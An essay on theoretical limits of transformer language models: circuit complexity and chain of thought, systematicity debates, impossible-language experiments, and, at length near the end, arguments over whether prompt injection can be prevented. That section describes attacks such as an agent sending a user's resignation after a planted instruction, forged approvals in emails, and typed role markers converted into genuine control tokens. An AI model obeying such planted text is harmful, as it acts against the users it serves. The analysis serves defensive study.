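Parity is in TC0, the class of problems solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many threshold gates. The 1986 network is essentially such a circuit, with two layers of threshold units for strings of any length. If the gates can compute only "and", "or" and "not", circuits within the same limits on layers and size cannot compute parity. Hard-attention transformers fall into this weaker class, called AC0, which is another explanation for why they cannot compute parity.

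Solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether a given grammar can generate a given string are problems that probably lie outside TC0. Nobody has proved this, because nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey from August, still lists the question as open. The claim that a transformer cannot solve these problems in one pass therefore rests on a widely held conjecture as well as a theorem.

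Merrill and Sabharwal caution that the limits apply only to large enough inputs and that the proof does not cover a model that takes its own earlier output as input. Chatbots do this whenever they write more than one token.

### Eight bits, one step at a time

Suppose the model writes down the parity so far after each bit of 10110101:

| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
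| Parity so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last digit written gives the answer, which is odd. Each new digit is the XOR of the previous digit and the next bit, so the network repeats an operation on two symbols instead of processing all eight in one operation. The written digits serve as memory and let the number of sequential steps grow with the input. These written intermediate steps are called a chain of thought.

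A follow-up by Merrill and Sabharwal, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), proved that the gain depends on how many steps the model may write. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results for an input of length n:

| Steps written | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 |
| About log n | Still at most TC0 |
| About n | Parity and everything else that needs one reading and a fixed amount of memory, but nothing that needs more than about n² time |
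| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly P |
| No limit | Anything that any computer can compute |

The rows for n steps and for powers of n assume an idealized attention that averages over the top-scoring positions. In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer has no tape, so it writes a record of every move. To find the current symbol, it adds up the past moves to get the machine's position, finds the machine's last visit there, and retrieves the symbol written then. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a similar result for circuits. With T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve.

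Intermediate steps can also make a task learnable. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent, the standard training method, can teach a one-layer transformer to solve parity with a chain of thought if the training examples supply the correct earlier steps. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that one layer is not enough to solve parity in a single pass. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) also derives a much better guarantee for learning parity with intermediate steps than without them.

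The old limits still apply within each step. To write the next digit, the network has to pick out one bit from an ever longer text, and Hahn's 1/n bound applies to that task. Chiang and Cholak saw the effect in an even simpler task, reporting whether a string begins with a 1. Transformers trained on short strings had trouble with longer ones. Multiplying the attention scores by log n, which keeps attention concentrated as the text grows, fixed the problem and also helped with machine translation of longer texts.

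### An argument that models cannot do symbolic computation

Some arguments about language models resemble these theorems but lack a proof of the crucial step. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) begins with an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 incorrectly gave 9.11 as the larger of 9.9 and 9.11. The model could still describe the correct method, and it got the same comparison right when working through it as a teaching example.

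Zhang traces such errors to three features of language models. A token's embedding averages over the many contexts in which the token occurs, so a digit never gets a stable mathematical meaning. The feedforward layers fit patterns because no weights can make them perform exact symbolic operations, which Zhang calls an "architectural impossibility." Training on next-token prediction does not connect a model's description of a procedure to its execution of it. Zhang concludes that the failures will persist across model families and sizes until the architecture changes.

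The example is evidence that a good explanation does not guarantee a correct calculation, but it is poor evidence of an architectural limit, because comparing two decimals is well within TC0. A circuit can check every digit position in parallel to find the one where the digits differ and all earlier digits agree.

The claim about feedforward layers is too broad. In Chiang and Cholak's network, a feedforward layer of ReLU units, the type Zhang analyzes, singles out position 5 exactly. The counting networks of Lee and colleagues learned a symbolic task without error in the range tested. A ReLU layer does, however, compute a function made of finitely many linear pieces, so it cannot multiply two arbitrary numbers exactly if it receives each as a single quantity. This limit does not prevent a model from multiplying digit by digit.

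Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that perfectly carries out any instruction written as a TC0 circuit. The architecture therefore allows a description to control a calculation, but the construction does not show whether ordinary training produces that ability.

### Mathematics in 2026

Since then, AI systems have solved famous problems in mathematics, which depends on long chains of exact symbolic reasoning. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that a few years ago people mocked models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

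In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples, so most of the work was not a search for a single exception. Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, writes in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI's papers contain clever new ideas that mathematicians could build on once they understood them.

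Zhang's analysis excludes external tools and explicit reasoning scaffolds, so these results do not refute it as a description of a model that answers immediately. Zhang also says that written steps and tools work around the limitation without removing it. But Zhang predicts that reasoning models likely face similar constraints, and that prediction has held up poorly. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that essentially all large language models in use still rely on transformers, so a change of architecture does not explain this.

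The assumption that a fixed number of sequential operations lies between the question and the answer no longer holds. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of OpenAI's results took between 1 million and 20 million tokens. A 100-layer network that writes a million tokens can perform up to 100 million layers of computation in sequence, instead of 100.

Another assumption, that the network does all the computing, fails when a model uses tools. If a model sends two long numbers to a calculator program, the program multiplies them exactly, whatever the model's weights are. The model still has to choose the right operation and copy the numbers correctly. Zhang cites work in which language models did better by writing programs for a computer to run than by calculating in a chain of thought.

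### Limits that remain

A model that must answer in one token, with no written steps, is still confined to TC0. Allowing a number of steps proportional to log n leaves a transformer in the same class, as the table shows. For hard-attention transformers, *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of steps needed for parity must grow at least in proportion to the length of the string. An operator who cuts a model's reasoning short to save money can therefore leave it unable to do some tasks it could otherwise do.

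Even with an unlimited chain of thought, a transformer has the same limits as computers in general. Like a Turing machine, it cannot decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Real models also have a maximum context length, which limits how much of their own working they can hold at once.

Finally, the existence theorems assume that every step is correct. Suppose a model computes parity step by step and gets each step right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors. On a string of 1,000 bits, its final answer is right when the number of errors is even, since two errors cancel out. The probability of that is

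> ½ (1 + 0.998^1000) ≈ 57%

which is little better than tossing a coin, although the architecture permits perfect accuracy and each step is very reliable.

Long mathematical proofs face the same danger, and an outside check can catch errors that the model misses. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid, whatever the weights of the model that wrote it. Across all 372 results, Leech and colleagues counted three proofs withdrawn and 14 others repaired within days of the release.

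## Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematic thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn objected in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that neural networks permit too much, whereas the proofs about perceptrons and transformers concern architectures that permit too little. They were criticizing connectionism, the theory that the mind itself works like a neural network.

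Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and that anyone who can think one of these thoughts can think the other. They called this property systematicity. A tourist with a phrase book might learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn used the word "punctate" for a mind without systematicity, such as one that could think seventy-four unrelated thoughts and no others.

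The older, classical theory of the mind explains systematicity by giving thoughts parts, as sentences have words. Write "John loves the girl" as aRb, where a is John, b is the girl and R is loving. A system that builds aRb from these parts, with a rule that lets any name fill either slot, can also build bRa. In a network of the 1980s, one node could stand for aRb and another for bRa, and the presence of one node implied nothing about the other. Someone could build a network that inferred "John went to the store" from a list of two or four people who went, but not from a list of three. The argument is therefore:

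1. In people, the ability to think aRb and the ability to think bRa always go together.
2. A network has no built-in constituent structure, so its architecture allows either ability without the other.
3. A theory that allows the two abilities to come apart does not explain why they never do.
4. Therefore the mind, at the level of thoughts, is not merely a network.

### What must hold and what can hold

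Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be systematic. They granted that it could implement a classical system, and that an engineer could give every network with an aRb node a bRa node as well. They objected that a theory of the mind also needs a mechanism that enforces this pairing.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the point with a language that has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A plain list is probably the most efficient way to store this language, and a mind with that list would behave perfectly. But a list could equally well contain only three of the sentences, so if every speaker has all four, the list does not explain why.

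The sound part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is that a network's architecture alone does not guarantee systematic behavior. For someone who wants a guarantee about a machine, this is a weak claim, because the training method or a check of the finished network could still provide one, as happened with the counting networks of Lee and colleagues.

Researchers disagree about how much a good training method would prove. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) holds that a single compositional network would not contradict the 1988 paper, but that a learning method that reliably produced such networks would. Goodale and Mascarenhas require more, because they think even perfect behavior leaves open why these systems are systematic.

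A related argument in the 1988 paper has held up poorly. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that networks "cannot, by their very nature, support an expandable memory", because adding memory meant adding units and so changing the machine. But a chain of thought extends a language model's memory without changing its weights.

### Binding names to roles

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky accepted that systematicity is automatic in a classical system but takes ingenuity to achieve in a network. He proposed representing a thought by combining each filler, such as John, with the role it plays, such as the one who loves. They are combined with a tensor product, which multiplies every number in the list representing the filler by every number in the list representing the role.

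Suppose John is (1, 2), the girl is (3, 1), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1). We leave out the verb to keep the example small.

> John as lover: (1×1, 1×1, 2×1, 2×1) = (1, 1, 2, 2)
>
> the girl as loved one: (3×1, 3×−1, 1×1, 1×−1) = (3, −3, 1, −1)
>
> John loves the girl: (1, 1, 2, 2) + (3, −3, 1, −1) = (4, −2, 3, 1)

Swapping the roles gives (3, 3, 1, 1) + (1, −1, 2, −2) = (4, 2, 3, −1), so the two thoughts get different representations. Adding the fillers without roles would give (4, 3) for both thoughts.

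The network can also recover the parts. To find the lover in (4, −2, 3, 1), take the numbers in pairs, multiply each pair by the role (1, 1), add, and divide by two:

> (4×1 + −2×1) / 2 = 1 and (3×1 + 1×1) / 2 = 2

The result is (1, 2), the vector for John. The same steps with (1, −1) give (3, 1), the vector for the girl. These steps recover any filler exactly because the two role vectors are at right angles.

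Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the list for John, (1, 2), is not really a part of (4, −2, 3, 1). A written sentence contains the word "John", but (1, 2) appears nowhere in those four numbers, so they argued that it cannot cause anything the network does. They also repeated the original complaint that although a designer can wire a network to represent aRb exactly when it represents bRa, the same architecture lets the designer pair aRb with some unrelated thought instead.

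The objection about causes looks weak, because a simple calculation on the four numbers can produce an output that depends only on who the lover is. In a related result, the philosopher David Chalmers reported in 1990 that a network had learned to turn active sentences into passive ones by working on compressed representations of whole sentences, without first unpacking them into words.

The complaint about design is harder to answer. It applies to any network that has to learn its bindings. Engineers can avoid it by fixing the multiplication in the architecture and letting every filler enter every role, but then they have built in the roles. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin argues that a connectionist theory either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a "language of thought", the structured symbols of the classical theory, and so offers no alternative to that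 theory. This is a problem for a rival theory of the mind, but an engineer who only wants a dependable machine can accept the second option.

Built-in roles seem to help. *Systematicity*, a comparison of people with simulated networks, found that two common kinds of network generalized less than people did, and that tensor networks overcame this limitation. But six years after the original challenge, *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) listed several models that supposedly met it and found it generally unclear whether they did.

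### Does the argument prove too much, or too little?

Chalmers also offered what he called the simplest refutation. Fodor and Pylyshyn admit that a network can implement a classical system. Such a network is systematic, so any argument that no network can be systematic must contain a mistake.

This objection works against anyone who reads the 1988 paper as an impossibility proof, but it is weaker against the claim about explanation. Defenders of that claim can say that the network in Chalmers's example is systematic because of the classical structure it implements, and that being a network contributes nothing.

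The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that classical systems do not guarantee systematicity either. A classical grammar can contain a rule that only Ann may introduce people and that Ann may never be introduced. It then produces "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Bill introduced Ann to Claire", although both have the same kinds of parts. Goodale and Mascarenhas discuss a grammar of this sort. They answer that classical systems are systematic "by default", because the restricted grammar is more complicated than the unrestricted one and would need some special motivation.

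However, this default does not guarantee systematicity. Excluding the odd grammar requires an extra assumption that minds use simple rules, and a connectionist could try to make a similar assumption about what training favors. Ordinary software is classical, yet it often has punctate gaps. For example, a web form can accept an apostrophe in a surname and reject it in a first name. Programmers remove such gaps by writing the rule correctly and checking it, because using symbols does not remove them automatically.

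### From "jump twice" to invented words

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned the philosophical question into an experiment in 2018. Their test, SCAN, has about 20,000 commands such as "jump twice", which a network must translate into a sequence of actions, here JUMP JUMP. They first trained recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, on a random 80% of the commands, and the networks got more than 99% of the rest right. In a second experiment, the training examples included "jump" only on its own, while other verbs appeared in every kind of combination. The best network then got only about 1% of new commands such as "jump twice" right, even though it had learned "walk twice" and "run twice".

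The networks had learned something close to a list of set phrases, but the result applied only to those networks with that training. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google got a large language model to solve at least 99% of SCAN from 14 worked examples by prompting it to break each command into simpler ones. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model solved 16%.

In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Lake and Baroni described a training method they called meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a transformer on many tiny invented languages instead of one. Each language had four words for colored discs and three words for operations on them. In one language, "fep" might mean a blue disc and "blicket" might mean "repeat the previous meaning three times", so "fep blicket" means three blue discs. Each input contained a handful of translated examples and a new phrase, which the network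 had to translate. One color word appeared only by itself in the examples, like "jump" in SCAN, and the new phrase combined it with the operations.

People who took the same test without special training gave the systematic answer about 81% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 58% of the time. Lake and Baroni reported that one version of their network was perfectly systematic on the test phrases, and concluded that they had met the 1988 challenge.

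Goodale and Mascarenhas tested that network on 100 new phrases, randomly generated from the same grammar, and tried each with every assignment of words to colors. The network was perfect on 51 phrases, partly right on 24, and wrong every time on 25. Its accuracy also depended on details that should not matter. On one phrase, accuracy was 62% when the word that appeared only by itself meant green and 16% when it meant yellow.

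The researchers had trained the network on rules that produced between two and eight discs. It could not learn to repeat a color nine times, or even once. When they retrained it without rules of length four, it could not reliably handle four repetitions, although the training still included three and five. This is close to an absurd case Fodor and Pylyshyn had imagined, a mind that can draw an inference from lists of some lengths but not from others in between. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new phrases. They concede that people might fail in the same ways, but strongly doubt it.

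### Easy questions, every time

The networks in these experiments were small. The closest evidence for the strongest current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google test that appeared on November 24. Most people find its 544 questions easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

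Of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 86%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

Most tests measure what a model can do in at least one of several attempts. By that measure the top five models scored 100%, so they could answer questions from every family. The stricter score measures what a model does every time. The gap between the two scores was about 8 percentage points for the steadiest model and 80 for the least steady. The same generation of models that proves famous theorems can miscount mugs, so improvement in what models can do at their best is little evidence that they will do it reliably.

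A low floor doesn't necessarily mean that the models are punctate. People miscount mugs too, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about what a mind is capable of, not about every performance. If a model is right 97% of the time and its slips are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97^4), even if it has no trouble with any particular variant. Vision errors also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so most of the failures are poor evidence about how models handle sentence structure. Random slips and gaps in ability both rule out a guarantee, but taking a majority vote over several tries reduces random slips and doesn't help when the model gets the same variant wrong nearly every time.

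Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Even if the 136 families were a random sample of easy tasks, a perfect score would only put the failure rate below about 2.2%, by the rule of three.

### Impossible languages

In a 2023 *New York Times* essay, the linguist Noam Chomsky, with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, also complained that networks permit too much. The essay describes ChatGPT and similar programs as "by design, unlimited in what they can 'learn'", and as "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible" (quoted in Bowers and Mitchell, 2025, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*). On this view, people have an innate grammar that restricts which languages they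 can acquire, while language models have none and so can learn languages that no child could.

A standard example of an impossible language is one whose rules depend on counting words. To turn "The dog will bark" into a question, English speakers move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, and they need the sentence's structure to find that verb. A rule that moved the third word would also work here, but it would turn "The dog in the corner will bark" into "In the dog the corner will bark?" Linguists have found structure-dependent rules everywhere, but no rules based purely on counting words.

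Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in *Mission* by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on each of about a dozen altered versions of a collection of English text. In some versions they shuffled the words of every sentence, and in others they reversed them. In the subtlest version, WordHop, they put a marker for singular or plural four words after the verb, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". In the control version, NoHop, the marker came straight after the verb.

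The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the impossible versions, and random shuffles were the hardest. The differences between WordHop and NoHop were small overall, but the models predicted the marker itself better in NoHop. The researchers suggest that the advantage of natural languages comes from information locality, the tendency of words that predict one another to be close together, which suits a network that learns by predicting the next word. If so, the models have a bias toward natural languages that nobody built in as a rule of grammar.

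Critics have since weakened that result. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, points out that NoHop and WordHop differ in distance as well as in counting, since the marker is next to the verb in NoHop and four words away in WordHop. A fair test would compare WordHop with a language that also separates the marker from the verb but uses a structural rule, such as placing the marker after the verb's object. Bowers and Mitchell add that the models learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English. The much harder ones were random or used a different scrambling rule for each sentence length, and any learner would find those hard.

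The pattern also does not hold across languages. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the experiment in nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. In most cases GPT-2 learned the impossible version as easily as the real one, and sometimes more easily.

The difference affects larger models even less. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much higher perplexity was on WordHop than on its control. The gap was 32.9% for GPT-2, 14.5% for a Llama model with 1 billion weights and 1.2% for a Qwen model with 14 billion. The larger models had already trained on huge amounts of ordinary text before the researchers fine-tuned them on the altered versions, so their smaller gaps could reflect that training as well as their size. Random shuffling remained hard for models of every size.

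Chomsky and his co-authors were therefore wrong that models learn every impossible language as easily as a possible one, but right about many of the interesting cases. Those cases count against language models as theories of how children learn, but they do not show that a trained model cannot tell good sentences from bad ones. In the experiments of Kallini and colleagues, models trained on NoHop assigned high probability to the marker after the verb and low probability to sentences without it. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about the models it tested. However, these models were multilingual, and the paper acknowledges that they may have learned a pattern forbidden in one language from another that allows it.

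## Data and command: the argument that prompt injection cannot be prevented

In 2023 a course on writing prompts, made in partnership with OpenAI, advised developers to put delimiters, such as a row of backticks, around untrusted text so that the model would summarize the text and not follow it. Simon Willison (2023) replied in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection* that this doesn't work. The model receives the whole prompt, including the delimiters, as a list of integers, one for each token, and nothing in that list reliably separates instructions from user input. An attacker can choose from an effectively infinite set of such lists.

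The point about integers is weaker than it seems, because a list of integers can record who wrote each part, as role tags do. Every computer file is also a list of integers, including those used by programs that keep commands and data strictly apart. The point about attackers matters more, because whatever the model has learned about following instructions must work for every list an attacker might try.

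In May 2024 the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compared language models to the old telephone network, which carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices. He wrote that "we can’t separate an LLM’s data from its commands", because people want a model whose behavior changes with its input. But he predicts at both the start and end of the essay that some researcher will someday separate the two, so "can't" applies only to current models. He also describes language models as modifying themselves in response to data. Training does change a model's weights, but the weights of a recruiter's model stay fixed while it reads a CV.

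The National Cyber Security Centre's post of December 2025 is more careful. David C discusses detecting attacks, training models to prioritise instructions and highlighting which text is data, and describes all three as attempts to overlay a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that lacks it. For most of the post, David C says only that full mitigation may never come, but one sentence states outright that the risk can't be mitigated.

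Put together, the argument runs:

1. A model receives trusted commands and untrusted text as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in its architecture makes it treat them differently.
2. To resist prompt injection, it must follow commands from one source and not from the other.
3. An attacker can vary the wording without limit.
4. A distinction that only training supplies will fail for some wording.
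5. Therefore some planted command will always succeed.

Step 4 is the linking premise, and none of the three writers argues for it at length. Their main support is that people keep breaking defenses. This is good evidence about those defenses, but it doesn't show that every possible set of weights has a wording that breaks it.

### Scams and forged approvals

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in the same month as the National Cyber Security Centre, but for a different reason. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concerns a web browser with a built-in agent, a model that reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained another model to search for attacks on this agent, then trained the agent against the attacks it found. In one of these attacks, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the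 user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI expects adversaries to keep adapting and says that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It calls deterministic guarantees "challenging" but does not say they are impossible.

People fall for scams even though their employer's voice and a stranger's email reach them through different channels, so the comparison with scams doesn't depend on networks lacking a distinction between data and command. If engineers built a network with separate inputs for data and commands, Willison's and Schneier's reason for pessimism would largely disappear, but OpenAI's would remain.

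Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give this second reason a mathematical form. Suppose an email asks an office assistant to process a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The assistant can't tell whether the approval is real by sorting the email into instructions and data. An attacker could have invented the approval, and everything the assistant can observe would be the same as if it were genuine. If the assistant pays with probability p, it pays an attacker with probability p when the approval is fake and turns away an honest traveler with probability 1 − p when it is genuine, so the two error rates always add up to 100%.

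This is the erasure theorem again, with the email as the first stage. It holds for any network, with one input or two, and for a human clerk. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that such a pair of worlds always exists, because that depends on what the assistant can check. A clerk, for example, can telephone the department head. They also argue informally that no set of checks will cover every story an attacker could tell, and they expect the ambiguity to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

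They also tried two filters from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. One email in each pair claimed some authority, such as a company policy that let the assistant send acknowledgments, and the other made a neutral request. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two apart, where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Meta had built them to catch blunter attacks. A filter trained on claims of authority would presumably spot them better, but it still couldn't determine from the email alone which claims were true.

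*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating instructions from data as an open research problem, "if attainable", and adds that separation alone probably wouldn't be enough. An agent that follows no outside instructions can still copy a false value from a web page into a tool. Similarly, a recruiter's model could ignore every planted command and still give an applicant a high score for an invented degree.

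### A theorem about meaning and encoding

In June 2026 three independent researchers, Dewank Pant, Shruti Lohani and Avijit Kumar, tried to prove what the earlier writers had asserted. The theorem in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* covers systems that meet three conditions. Trusted and untrusted text go through the same network, no mechanism outside the user's control separates their effects, and the network itself makes the decisions that matter for security, such as whether to refuse a request, use a tool or write to memory. The theorem doesn't cover systems where a separate program authorizes tool use.

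The paper defines a security property called semantic-faithful control:

> if u and u′ have the same meaning, then C(s, u) = C(s, u′)

Here s is the trusted instruction, u and u′ are two versions of the untrusted text, and C gives the probabilities of the security decisions. "The same meaning" covers changes of encoding, such as swapping letters for lookalikes or adding meaningless text. The decisions may depend on the content of a CV but not on how the candidate encoded it.

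Neither semantic-faithful control nor immunity to prompt injection implies the other. A model that obeys every planted command in every spelling, alphabet and language has perfect semantic-faithful control, because its decisions depend only on meaning, but every attack on it succeeds. A model that never obeys a planted command is immune, but it violates the property if it refuses to score a CV slightly more often when the CV is in capital letters. The paper's corollary nevertheless derives the impossibility of "perfect prompt-injection prevention" from the impossibility of semantic-faithful control. That does not follow, even if the proof about semantic-faithful control is flawless.

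### Guessing where a word came from

The proof starts from the shared embedding, in which the word "approve" has the same list of numbers whether the recruiter or the candidate wrote it. The researchers compared public collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that 61.5% to 82.3% of the tokens in the prompts also occurred in the messages, depending on the model's vocabulary.

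Next comes a formula for how well anyone could guess a token's provenance, meaning whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, from its representation in the network:

> P = ½ (1 − TV)

P is the error rate of the best possible guesser when half the cases are trusted. TV is the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no outcome in common. Suppose the representation can take only three values:

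| Representation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted text | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Untrusted text | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the rows: ½ (0.9 + 0 + 0.9) = 0.9. The best guesser is always right about A and C but can do no better than chance on B. Since B occurs 10% of the time, the guesser is wrong 5% of the time, which matches the formula.

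A 5% error in guessing doesn't mean that 5% of attacks succeed. If a system treated every B as untrusted, no untrusted text would pass as trusted, but the system would ignore 10% of the genuine instructions. Perfect security is therefore still possible, but it would make the system less useful, a tradeoff like the one between the two error rates in the refund case.

The formula is a standard result in statistics, so the argument depends on whether the total variation distance is below 1. It is for embeddings, because a word shared by both sources has the same embedding in each. But models make decisions from contextual states, the representations that form after attention has mixed in information from earlier tokens. Pant, Lohani and Kumar assume an overlap for these states rather than deriving one.

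The defense of the assumption is that complete separation would leave the model unable to process user input in the same space as instructions. This doesn't follow, because two sets of points can share a space without touching. For example, in the decoder without positional encodings, "dog" had the value 1/2 in one sentence and 1/4 in the other, and the same network could work with both.

For models with secure role tags, the assumption may even be false. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved that two different prompts almost surely lead a decoder to different final states, so the state at any token almost surely determines the text up to that token. If only the provider's software can insert a genuine tag, that text determines whose segment the token is in. No state could then arise from both a trusted and an untrusted token, so the total variation distance would be 1 and the minimum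 error zero. Reaching that minimum would take exact arithmetic and a guesser of unlimited skill, and no one has shown that a trained model comes close. But anyone who claims that the shared network makes perfect recovery impossible has to rule this case out, and the paper only assumes that it doesn't occur.

The overlap is real in the case described earlier, in which a program joins the recruiter's instruction to the CV without any marker.

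A second bound in the paper applies to an attacker who chooses untrusted text that resembles trusted text as closely as possible. The researchers expect the guesser's error to approach 50% as the attacker's budget grows, but they say this expectation is empirical and that they have not proved it.

### Markers that users cannot type

The paper dismisses role tags because they are tokens in the model's vocabulary, so an attacker can include them in a message. This was true of some models. *Control Tokens*, a documentation page from the French AI company Mistral, explains that the company's first tokenizer, the program that turns text into token numbers, processed role markers as ordinary text, so users could type their own. All its later tokenizers use control tokens, which are numbers that no string of characters converts into. One of the two models that Pant, Lohani and Kumar tested, Mistral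 7B Instruct v0.2, uses the first tokenizer, according to Mistral's guide to its chat formats.

Reserved numbers help only if the software around the model doesn't convert ordinary text into them. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relays a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that many programs make this mistake. In an example with Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, a popular software library turned the typed characters of a role marker into token 32001, the genuine marker. With a different setting, added in August 2023, the same characters became six ordinary tokens. A developer can find this bug by reading the code and fix it for every input, but nobody knows how to do the same for a model's tendency to obey injected instructions.

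Reserved tokens can mark the privileges of other tokens, although the weights still determine what the model does with the mark. The claim that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges", from a passage quoted by Willison (2025), is therefore too strong.

Role tags had little effect in the models that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell examined. The researchers put identical snippets of web text inside five different role tags and trained a probe to identify the tag from the network's activations. They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the probe assigned the model's private reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% when the researchers deleted all the tags, and 85% when they tagged the whole conversation as the user's words. They conclude that the network represents a role's tag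 and its typical style as the same feature, and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict. In their extended write-up, they call the tag one signal among many, though the only secure one.

In June 2026, Willison read the work of Ye and colleagues as confirmation that it is "not possible" for models to tell privileged text from untrusted text. The experiments show only that particular trained models rely on the wrong cue. A probe also detects only one pattern in the activations, so information about the true tag could exist elsewhere in the network, even though these models make little use of it.

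### Reading a CV without obeying it

The theorem's next step follows the untrusted text through attention. At each layer, the state from which the model makes its decision is a weighted sum, which divides into two parts:

> new state = (sum over trusted tokens) + (sum over untrusted tokens)

If untrusted tokens get any attention, their content enters the calculation. This is true of any model that can do the job, since it has to read a CV to score it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar say this too. But a customer's surname also enters a parameterised database query and affects the result without becoming a command. So the fact that untrusted text influences a model's output doesn't show that the text is acting as a command.

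The pnote.eu newsletter essay *Prompt injection is not about segmentation* illustrates the difference. It describes a model that was asked to check the grammar of a draft message containing a request for a joke about pirates. The model told the joke, yet it correctly divided the same input into instruction and data when asked to do so separately. The essay concludes that the hard part is steering the model, not getting it to recognize which text is which. If so, even an error rate of zero in the provenance formula would not guarantee good behavior. The paper that presents the theorem accepts a similar point about position: a model that knew exactly where the untrusted text began could still be influenced by it.

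The argument depends mainly on its last step, the finite-coverage lemma. The number of ways to encode a CV without changing its meaning is infinite, or at least enormous, while training covers only finitely many of them. Correct behavior on those encodings does not entail correct behavior on the rest.

The lemma is sound as a statement about what a training record can prove, but the main proof uses it to draw a stronger conclusion. The proof takes an encoding u* from outside the training set, where nothing guarantees the right behavior, and concludes that Equation (1), the definition of semantic-faithful control, "fails on the pair". That step treats "not proved" as "false", the mistake behind the fourth question set out earlier. Lee and colleagues' five counting networks had a perfect record even though their correct answers on the training examples didn't entail it.

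The lemma would also apply to any function that a network learns, however harmless. Take a unit that receives two numbers, x and y, and returns w₁x + w₂y. The substrate doesn't require w₁ and w₂ to be equal, so it doesn't enforce the rule that pairs with the same sum should get the same output. Train the unit on two examples until it is exactly right:

> input (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ = 1
>
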